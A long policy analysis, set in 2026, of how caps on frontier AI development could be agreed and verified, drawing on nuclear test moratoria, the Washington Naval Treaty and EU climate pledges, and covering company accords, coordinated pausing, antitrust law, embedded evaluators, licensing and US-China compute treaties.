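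All three could detect large explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, but small underground ones were hard to tell from earthquakes. The West wanted inspections on Soviet territory. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would discover they had vastly exaggerated how many deliverable weapons they had, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. When Moscow proposed a voluntary moratorium on all major tests in March 1960, the West refused because it would have had no adequate way to detect tests, according to Time's *World test ban chronology*.

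The halt lasted almost three years. On 31 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and the next day it began an extensive series of tests. Premier Khrushchev blamed Western threats over Germany (Realtime1960s, *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*). Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, attribute the end of the halt to pressure for testing on both sides. The breach was visible at once, and the United States responded with an underground test two weeks later. But Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation" (Realtime1960s, *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*). The monitoring lag that gave Moscow its advantage therefore began with those preparations. In 1963 the three powers banned tests in the atmosphere, under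 water and in space, where they could detect them, and left underground testing legal.

Mikhail Gorbachev unilaterally halted Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to join. In March 1986 he promised not to test again until the Americans did, and the White House replied that it would need to test soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Extend A-Test Ban--as Long as U.S. Refrains*. The United States tested in April. The Soviet government said it was no longer bound by its promise but still didn't test, and Gorbachev later extended the halt to 1 January 1987. In December 1986, a group of senior Soviet officials proposed resuming tests after the first American test of the new year (Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues, 1986). The United States tested in early February 1987, and the Soviet Union tested on 26 February, almost 19 months after it had stopped.

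Verification was better this time. American scientists had monitoring equipment at the main Soviet test site until the Soviets ordered them to switch it off, days before the test, as NZPA-AP's *Soviets to resume N-testing* reported. But the evidence of Soviet restraint didn't change American policy, because the Reagan administration, like a player in a prisoner's dilemma, wanted to test regardless of what the Soviet Union did.

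Doubts about how much the Soviet Union had given up also weakened its example. Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* reported that NATO specialists believed the country had finished the tests it needed for two new missiles before it stopped testing. Sceptics made a similar complaint about Anthropic's training delay. A US government analysis, FBIS (1986), judged that Gorbachev was speaking mainly to Western critics of the Reagan administration and might be under pressure at home to resume testing.

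### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a collective limit on battleships and similar large warships. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of these ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Japan had resisted a lower limit than the United States and Britain, but accepted it when they agreed not to fortify most of their Pacific islands.

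The cap made governments destroy ships they had already paid for. In 1924, the US Navy sank the unfinished battleship *Washington* as a target. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but governments had to report the main details of new ships, and a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreigners could often observe. Governments could count each other's ships far more easily than they could check their tonnage. Italy and Japan both built cruisers about a tenth or more above the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons.

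The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 didn't limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed by building those instead. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on a limit, but a second treaty set one in 1930. A cap on training compute could similarly push developers to compete on better algorithms.

Japan wanted equality with the other two large navies, and in December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that the treaty required for leaving at the end of 1936. In 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a successor treaty with an escape clause that let them build larger ships and guns if outsiders exceeded its limits or refused to join. Japan stayed out, and by 1938 the three had raised the limits to 16-inch guns and 45,000 tons. Japan was by then building the *Yamato*, of more than 60,000 tons, behind screens. The earlier cap had been easier to maintain because navies could see what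 the others were building, which had depended partly on Japan's willingness to build in the open.

### The European Union's conditional offer

The European Union made both a unilateral and a conditional promise to cut greenhouse gas emissions. It committed to cutting them to 20 percent below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. It offered to cut them by 30 percent if other developed countries made comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed according to their responsibilities and capabilities (European Commission, 2009).

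The Union's main difficulty was deciding what counted as comparable, not checking compliance, since governments could see one another's emissions in published national inventories. In a presentation, the European Union (2011) calculated that developed countries' pledges added up to cuts of 13 to 18 percent, well short of the 25 to 40 percent it considered necessary. It also noted that comparability depended on several criteria.

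No other major industrial power had matched the offer at the Copenhagen summit of December 2009. When the Commission reopened the question of a deeper cut the following May, the French and German economy and industry ministers objected, according to Terra Daily's *EU cools rhetoric on deeper unilateral emissions cuts*. In November 2011 the Union's lead negotiator said that relaxing the condition was "politically not on the cards", as Eco-Business' *EU 30 pct CO2 cut still on offer for climate talks* reported. The condition was never met, and for the Paris talks of 2015 the Union explicitly rejected conditional targets as a bargaining tool, according to Carbon Brief's *How ambitious is the EU’s offer to the Paris climate change talks?*

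The EU kept its word, but its offer seems to have changed nobody's policy. CAN Europe's *Europe's -20% emissions target is far too weak* (2009), a campaign briefing, argued that the unconditional target required virtually no effort, so Europe could not justify making further cuts conditional on what others did. WRI's *EU Announces its New Climate Action Commitment (INDC)* notes that by 2015 emissions were already 19 percent below the 1990 level, although Europe's recession had helped. An assurance contract would at least have specified who had to sign and what each signatory had to do.

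### How AI compares

| | Parties | How others could see a breach | Gain from defecting | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Three, with France outside | Large tests at once; small underground tests and preparations poorly | Military | Months to prepare a test series |
| Soviet moratorium, 1985–87 | One, hoping for a second | Instruments at the test site and abroad | Military | Years to develop a weapon |
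| Washington Naval Treaty | Five | Reports and visible shipyards; tonnage easy to understate | Military, at great public expense | Years to build a ship |
| EU offer | The EU and all major emitters | Published inventories, after a delay | Lower costs for industry | Years to change emissions |
| Frontier AI | Several companies in at least two countries | Releases at once; training and internal use poorly | Revenue, investment and military advantage | Months between leading developers |

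The most obvious difficulty that AI shares with these cases is that limits don't bind outsiders. France had promised nothing in 1958 and tested its first bomb in 1960, and Japan's absence from the 1936 naval treaty led the members to loosen its limits. AI has more potential outsiders than either case did, and some of them can copy the leaders' methods.

AI differs from the three military cases because it is commercially valuable. Caps on bombs and battleships saved governments money, but a cap on AI can cost a developer the revenue that a better model would bring in. The European case is closer to AI in this respect, and ministers responsible for industry were among those who opposed going further alone.

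None of the four arrangements ended because someone caught a party cheating in secret. The Soviet Union announced its tests in 1961, the United States never accepted Gorbachev's condition, Japan gave formal notice, and the European Union openly declined to go further. But the Soviet Union did secretly break another agreement, running a large weapons programme for years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The four cases were chosen for their different structures, so they can't show how common secret cheating is or how often caps hold.

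The speed of AI development may be the hardest difference from earlier technologies to overcome. Japan's two years' notice gave other navies time to design new ships before the limits lapsed. Leading AI developers are months apart, so a party that prepared openly for two years could be several generations of models ahead by the end of its notice period. Rivals that watch only for large training runs would also miss continued work on algorithms, much as the Soviet Union prepared during the moratorium without giving warning.

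## What limit could companies in one country agree on or be ordered to keep?

Companies in one country can sign contracts that a judge will enforce, and their government can order them to stop, as the United States showed when it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026. The governments that limited battleships and nuclear tests had no court above them, so a domestic cap could be much firmer than a treaty, although it would bind nobody abroad. The arrangements that American companies and officials signed or proposed in 2026 range from a promise to hold audits to something close to a licence to train.

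### What the companies have signed

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked only for the means to slow down, through an international effort with US government support. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that laboratories should start designing these tools before the government gets involved.

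In September Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, the governments of those countries would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Now, he argues, an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

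Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed, but they left open what the limit would be and who would check it. According to Parekh's summary, Washington then called the idea a hoax.

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains:

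1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

None of the four layers limits what a company may train or release. The first comes closest, because it requires a company to watch for dangerous capabilities and remedy any it finds, but the company can choose a remedy that involves no delay. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who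 had opposed Amodei's plan that same month, was able to sign. Amazon, which also develops large AI models, was not among the six.

The federal government also reviews frontier models under a voluntary framework that supports an executive order of 2 June. The framework was still unpublished in September, when a coalition of advocates asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A confidential review may help the government prepare for a dangerous model, but it can't assure a developer that its rivals are holding back.

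### Pausing together

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes how a limit among companies might work. Under this scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the others, which pause related work too. Researchers then analyse the capability and put precautions in place, and everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

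Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pausing scheme for AI developers. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure pushes developers to do it. In the second, developers agree with one another to pause under stated conditions. In the third, they use the same auditor and agree to pause if any participant's model fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

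The scheme removes most of what a developer would lose by stopping alone. A leader with a two-month lead that stops alone for six months restarts four months behind. If all its rivals stop too, it keeps its two-month lead, and the frontier is delayed by six months instead of two. A leader therefore has less reason to hide a bad test result. The trigger is also easier to apply than Anthropic's matching clause, since nobody has to judge whether every competitor is careful.

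Under a shared trigger, a false alarm at one company pauses them all. If five companies each test three models a year, and each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly failing a safe model, the chance of at least one needless pause a year is 54 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁵). Companies would soon tire of these pauses unless a quick second test could lift them. A company might also abuse the trigger, for example by reporting a failure to stop its competitors while its own new data centre was running late. A single auditor would help with both problems and make it harder for a company to test its own model leniently.

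On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared limits on superintelligence relative to people, which laboratories would raise only as they proved their safeguards. This proposal broadly resembles the second version. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called for voluntary slowdowns. But as Parekh points out, OpenAI proposed no role for government, no waiting period and no enforcement. It is also unclear how the limits would be measured. People can do more with AI tools than without them, so a limit defined relative to people might rise whenever the tools improved.

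### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Coordinated pausing may break American antitrust law if it rests on an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a bare agreement among competitors to fix prices or cut output without examining its effects. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. A capability cap is an agreement among competitors not to make a better product for a while, so a plaintiff would call it a cartel, though the developers would call it a safety standard.

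In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers over a joint limit on innovation, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies settled. An AI cap would hold back a dangerous technology rather than a safety technology, but the legal theory does not depend on that difference.

Danger to the public isn't a reliable defence either. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be unsafe. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, because a defendant can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says this case may rule out weighing safety benefits against lost competition.

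Courts have good reasons to be suspicious when competitors cite safety to justify a limit. In the 1980s a large American maker of steel electrical conduit and its allies packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the electrical code. The steel group cited a real hazard, the toxic fumes from burning plastic, but it also wanted to keep out a competitor. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that antitrust law applied.

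Even a public conditional promise carries some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, with using a call to investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. The rival had not accepted, but the commission treats the invitation itself as unlawful. The comparison is imperfect because a chief executive who says "we will stop if you stop" is talking about safety, not prices, but a cautious lawyer would still want to review the wording before the promise is made.

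A lawsuit followed nine days after Amodei's September essay. The plaintiffs claimed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI had coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs must prove an agreement, because companies may lawfully do the same thing independently. That should be difficult, since OpenAI and Anthropic each paused in the summer after their own security incidents.

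A real agreement would be easier to prove and could be expensive for the companies. Successful plaintiffs recover three times their loss, and any one member of a conspiracy can be liable for the whole amount. If a court found that a six-month joint pause had made subscriptions worth $1 a month less to 40 million people, the loss would be $240 million and the award $720 million. Present law therefore penalizes companies for keeping a joint cap, which would be stable only if breaking it were penalized.

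### Ways round the antitrust problem

The surest solution is for the government to set the limit. A company that obeys a law needs no agreement with its rivals, and courts generally protect companies that lobby for a law together. One of the Chamber's experts also argues that the country needs regulation in advance and no exemption, because developers have shown that they lack the incentive to keep people safe.

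Companies can also seek clearance before they act. The Justice Department issues business review letters, which state whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, and the FTC gives advisory opinions. Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, favoured such guidance and opposed an exemption, though the Chamber published their answers without names or a count. A review letter doesn't stop anyone else from suing, so companies that had one could still face a case like September's.

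Congress could also protect companies from private suits by passing an antitrust exemption, as it has done for farmers' cooperatives. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking exemptions to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Critics outside the government share his doubts. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and suggests how to structure safety talks until Washington takes the lead.

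The companies may need less antitrust relief than they have asked for. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing avenues leave more room for collective safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. This is probably true of much of that work. Companies that share test methods or write a common standard for securing weights can say that they still compete on everything else. Companies that agree not to train above a certain level for a year would find that much harder to claim. Existing law therefore leaves the most room for coordination that does little to limit capability, and a firm cap among American companies would probably need an act of Congress.

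### What an embedded evaluator could see

Whatever a limit's legal form, someone has to check compliance, because a company can carry out a forbidden training run or use an unreleased model for months without any visible sign. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would verify that the company keeps its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. He calls this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable.

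An evaluator with an employee's access could learn that a training run was planned before it started, for example from requests for computing power. The West had no such advance knowledge of the Soviet tests of 1961. The evaluator could also ask researchers what they were using a new model for. A project that managers deliberately kept off the company's ordinary systems would be harder to notice, although hiding a frontier training run would be risky because so many people are involved.

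Amodei says that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November, and that the White House Accord advocates similar steps for the whole industry. The steps are only loosely similar, because an outside auditor can meet the accord's third requirement by visiting periodically, and one who visits once a year can miss a breach for most of that year.

The model is bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Its record is mixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. They had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. Bank examiners also report confidentially to a government agency, not to other banks. That makes sense when the government enforces the rule, but if rivals are to enforce a cap by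 responding to breaches, an evaluator who isn't allowed to tell them anything doesn't help them detect a breach any sooner.

How much evaluators shorten the lag therefore depends on what they may report and when. Suppose an evaluator notices a breach after a week but can publish only in a quarterly report. Publication then comes 45 days later on average, so rivals learn of the breach after 52 days, which is most of a two-month lead. If the evaluator had to notify the other parties at once, the lag would be about a week. The notice need not reveal trade secrets, because "Company A is no longer in compliance" would be enough to release the others from a conditional cap.

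Who appoints and pays the evaluator also matters. If a company chooses its evaluator and can end the arrangement, the evaluator has a reason to please it. Anthropic has volunteered access for now, but a company that intended to break a cap could cancel access first. Cancelling would warn its rivals, though, if they heard about it promptly.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The law would have five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and limits on capability. The first three mostly produce information. Companies would have to assess each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, because even an unreleased model can misbehave or be stolen.

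Under the speed limit, a developer that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Parekh explains that during Anthropic's own 14-day wait, staff may use the new model for safety and security work.

A 60-day wait delays the next model by less than 60 days, because researchers keep working with the old model. Suppose the new model would make capability research *k* times as fast as the old one. During a wait of *w* days, researchers do work that would have taken *w*/*k* days with the new model, so the next model arrives *w*(1 − 1/*k*) days late. This assumes the wait is shorter than the time needed to develop the next model.

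| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |

The rule slows research only slightly while AI contributes little to it, and more as each new model becomes a better researcher. Regulators would not need to predict when that will happen. The delays also add up from one model to the next. In Gould and Bostock's simulation, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by a total of 126 days. That is useful, but far short of the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

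Developers could weaken the rule in several ways. If "significantly more capable" meant 20 percent better on some scale, a company could train four models in a row, each 10 percent better than the last, and end up 46 percent above where it started without ever having to wait. It could also use the 60 days to prepare experiments for the new model to run on day 61. Safety research is also hard to separate from capability research, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful too. Only somebody inside the company could enforce the distinction, which is a good reason to combine the speed limit with embedded evaluators.

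### A licence to train

The second and fifth parts of Amodei's outline go much further. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. If a model reached a capability threshold without matching safety and security, the government could block an internal training run as well as a release. Parekh calls the combination something close to a licence to train and considers it the most far-reaching idea in the essay. Amodei also asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

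This would be a collective cap that rises as safety improves, with an outside judge deciding whether a company has crossed the threshold. It would fix a serious weakness of the companies' own frameworks, which leave that decision to the company that wants to continue. An agency that can stop a training run would also do more than a fine, which only makes racing more expensive, because it could prevent the run altogether if it learned of it in time.

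In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. But the agency can't test a model before it is trained, so to block a training run in advance it would have to forecast the model's capabilities, which is hard, or use computing power as a rough guide. It could instead test the model at intervals during training and stop the run if a result came too close to the threshold. Like Anthropic, the agency would have trouble with ambiguous thresholds, but its decisions would at least be the same for every company.

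### State laws and the new Congress

Existing American law sets no limit on AI capability. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar. A state such as California could in principle go further and affect the whole country, because few American developers could afford to give up their customers there. However, the president has signed an order to curtail state AI laws.

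US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The bill sets no ceiling on capability. Developers that violated it would be fined at least $1 million a day, which is about half a percent of daily sales for a company with $65 billion in annual revenue. Fines that small would not deter a company that expected a breach to win it the market. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

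The November elections made stronger measures more likely. Democrats will control both houses from January, Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, and some senators want a special committee on AI, according to Parekh. But Trump could veto any bill, and he has said that the companies should police themselves. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses, and therefore many Republican votes. A law on testing or incident reports seems possible in 2027. A federal power to stop training runs seems unlikely before 2029, unless there is an accident or the White House changes its position.

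Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, so that states could add stricter rules, and he would keep companies liable for harm even if they had complied. Mowshowitz, who is critical of much else in the essay, strongly agrees on both points. He adds that liability is vital but not enough on its own, because it doesn't give companies the right incentives. A company can't pay damages greater than its own value, so the threat of damages stops growing once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds that amount.

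The next table sets out the main arrangements, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Arrangement | What it would limit | Who would check | Cost of a breach | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Nothing | Company staff, an outside auditor and the board | Embarrassment | Signed by six companies |
| Voluntary coordinated pause | Research related to a capability that failed a test | Each developer | Public criticism | Proposed |
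| OpenAI's shared limits | Superintelligence relative to people | Not specified | None specified | Proposed |
| Agreement with a single auditor | Research related to a capability that failed a test | The auditor | Whatever the contract provides | Proposed; antitrust risk |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing; requires publication and reports | The state | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| Speed limit in law | Use of a new model to build the next | Embedded evaluators and an agency | For legislators to decide | Proposed |
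| Capability thresholds in law | Training and release of models without matching safeguards | An agency or licensed testers | The government blocks the model | Proposed |

### Would a cap protect the companies that want it?

The administration's charge that AI companies support limits to keep out competitors is more plausible for some limits than for others. A ceiling on capability hurts the leader. If every American developer had to stop at the same level, a company two months behind would catch up in two months, and the leader would have nothing better to sell. A waiting period for each new model leaves the ranking roughly as it is. Expensive audits and licences favour large companies, because they cost about the same for a company with a thousandth of the revenue.

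A joint pause could also raise profits without keeping anyone out of the market, because the companies would save the cost of their next training runs while customers went on paying for the current models. A company may sincerely want a cap that also saves it money, but the possible profit is a good reason not to let the companies choose the cap's level and length themselves. Ferguson complains that they want both regulation and an exemption, but they would hardly need the exemption if the regulation contained the limit. The companies could show that they are sincere about this by supporting a bill that gives the decision to someone else, as Amodei's November outline does but OpenAI's proposal of the same day does not.

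The usual way to protect small companies is to exempt them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply their main duties only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, although an article in Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute that this spares them the burden. If a cap had the same exemption, a new laboratory with rich investors and few customers could escape it by reaching the frontier while earning much less than $500 million. A threshold based on a model's capability, or on the computing power used to train it, would cover such a laboratory and still exempt most start-ups.

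Critics of self-regulation object to all the voluntary arrangements because the companies write the standards, hire the auditors and stand to gain from a lenient result. Defenders can point out that such arrangements start sooner than laws and give legislators something to copy. California and New York did copy the duty to publish a frontier safety framework into law, but not the promise to pause that Anthropic later withdrew.

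### How much time a national cap could buy

A company might escape a domestic limit by moving its training abroad. The move would be slow because the company would need new data centres and permission to export the chips. Congress could also apply the same rules to any model sold in the United States. Foreign developers that already have chips and staff are a bigger problem for a domestic limit.

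As with a single company, a cap on all American developers delays the frontier by no more than their lead over the best foreign developer, as long as that developer keeps advancing at the same speed. Kimi's lag on public benchmarks suggests a lead of about three months, and Amodei's upper estimate is 12 months. A year-long halt in the United States would then delay the frontier by 3 to 12 months. If Chinese companies slowed to three-quarters of their old speed because they had less to copy, the lower figure would rise to six months.

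Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. Coordination can keep American companies from falling behind one another, but any delay shortens their shared lead over everyone else. Even on his upper estimate of that lead, the extra year he hopes for would use up all of it, and a second year would require Chinese developers to slow down as well.

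## Could a cap hold between the United States and China?

If every American developer slowed down, their nearest rivals would be Chinese, so opponents of a limit conclude that it would give China the lead. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which argued that a moratorium in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

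Advocates of slowing down reply that the United States can do so without losing its lead, because it has more computing power and can keep its best chips from China. In Senate testimony that presented Anthropic's views, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic attributes the democracies' large lead in computing power partly to export controls. Amodei therefore wants the United States to keep the controls while coordinating with China on safety.

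How much American developers can slow down without losing their lead depends on how much export controls slow China. Suppose the lead is three months, as public benchmarks suggest. If American developers halted for a year, they would still be level with their Chinese rivals at the end only if those rivals had slowed to a quarter of their old speed. If the Americans worked at half speed for that year instead, the Chinese would have to slow only to three-quarters. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022 and the gap is still only a few months, so the controls might offset a slowdown but probably not a long halt. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the belief that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. If that belief is wrong, losing a few months of lead matters less than either side of this argument assumes.

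An agreement with China could give the United States far more time than stopping alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

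### A ban on large training runs

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Their paper contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its main limits are on floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a training run, and on computer chips, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100.

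| What a party wants to do | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Train an existing model further, with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Train with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve in writing |
| Train with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Keep more than 16 H100s together (about $500,000 in 2025) | Only in a declared and monitored facility, within 120 days |

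The top limit, 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, is below what developers had already reached. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. People could keep using these models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but capability is too hard to forecast before training.

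If past trends continue, the computation needed to reach a given capability will fall to a third each year as methods improve. After three years, 16 chips could do what takes 432 today, and to keep the same assurance, inspectors would have to find clusters smaller than a single chip. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training across many small sites. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. The research restrictions are the most intrusive part of the plan, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike them but see no way to do without them.

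An Executive Council would run the treaty by consensus, with the United States and China as its first members. A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a challenge inspection being called, but the council has to approve the inspection. The United States or China could therefore block a search of its own territory, which is a serious weakness. A refusal would at least warn the other side, and each would keep using its own satellites and spies.

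China would have a reason to sign, because the draft gives sales of AI chips between members a presumption of approval and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. China could therefore expect to buy chips it cannot buy now, though inspectors would watch how it used them. Sales of chipmaking machines would still need the consent of the whole council. The United States would give up its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, in return for an assurance that China had stopped too.

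Scher and colleagues judged in November 2025 that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments put it in place at once. They based this partly on their belief that the models of the time could do little to advance AI research themselves. According to Amodei, AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because models increasingly help to build their successors. A treaty signed now would have to control what existing models do as well as what developers train. Scher and colleagues expect such controls to require much more invasive inspection.

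### Higher limits and later duties

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, would set the training limit a thousand times higher. His *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running it, the second of which restricts how much work a finished system can do at once. Holders of AI chips would report their computation to an agency in their own country and to a new international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Later, the chips would send this data directly to the international agency. The agency's members would agree on the limits and write them into national law.

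The MIRI draft restricts research, while Aguirre would let the agency lower the limit as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, a limit of 10²⁷ would have to fall to 10²⁴ in a little over six years. Each cut would forbid training runs that had been legal the year before, and companies that had bought chips for them would resist it.

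Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory and co-authors have proposed a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". Countries would sign now, but would have to stop unsafe training only when AI came close to an agreed danger level, such as the point at which people might lose control of it. Government AI safety institutes would audit developers above a compute threshold and could order a pause. A government that thinks the danger is remote would give up little by signing, and inspectors would have time to practise before anyone had to stop training.

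The weakness is the trigger for the pause, because no one can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. Scher and colleagues object to any plan to pause later for this reason. If auditors found such capabilities only after training, the model would already exist and someone could copy it. The institutes could act earlier to leave a margin for error, but governments that disagreed about the danger would also disagree about how large the margin should be.

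The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support for building it. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Polling by the Future of Life Institute, which published the statement, found that 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The statement specifies no threshold, inspector or penalty, so a government could endorse it without changing anything it does.

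### What inspectors could count

Inspectors could count AI chips because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce those chips. Inspectors would also have to cover China's own growing supply chain. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies the technical methods, such as chip tracking and on-site inspections, but legal, commercial and sovereignty problems are outside its scope. Those problems may be harder to solve, since each government would have to let a rival's inspectors into buildings where its companies keep their most valuable secrets.

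The next table combines Scher and colleagues' estimates of how easily others could find a data centre with the time the centre would need for a forbidden training run. The times follow from their assumption that 16 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

| H100s in one place | Could others find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 3 hours | 4 months |
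| 10,000 | Probably | 1 day | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Quite difficult | 4 months | 320 years |
| 16 | Allowed without monitoring | 2 years | 2,000 years |

Breaking Aguirre's limit within a year would take about 32,000 chips. They would draw more than 20 megawatts, and intelligence services could probably locate them. MIRI's limit could be broken with 32 chips, whose electricity use would hardly be noticeable in an office building. MIRI's lower limit gives more protection against a dangerous model, but it works only if inspectors find nearly every small cluster. Governments could search sales records, question data-centre technicians and require chip owners to register. These methods work well when a company is hiding chips from its government, but badly when the government itself is hiding them.

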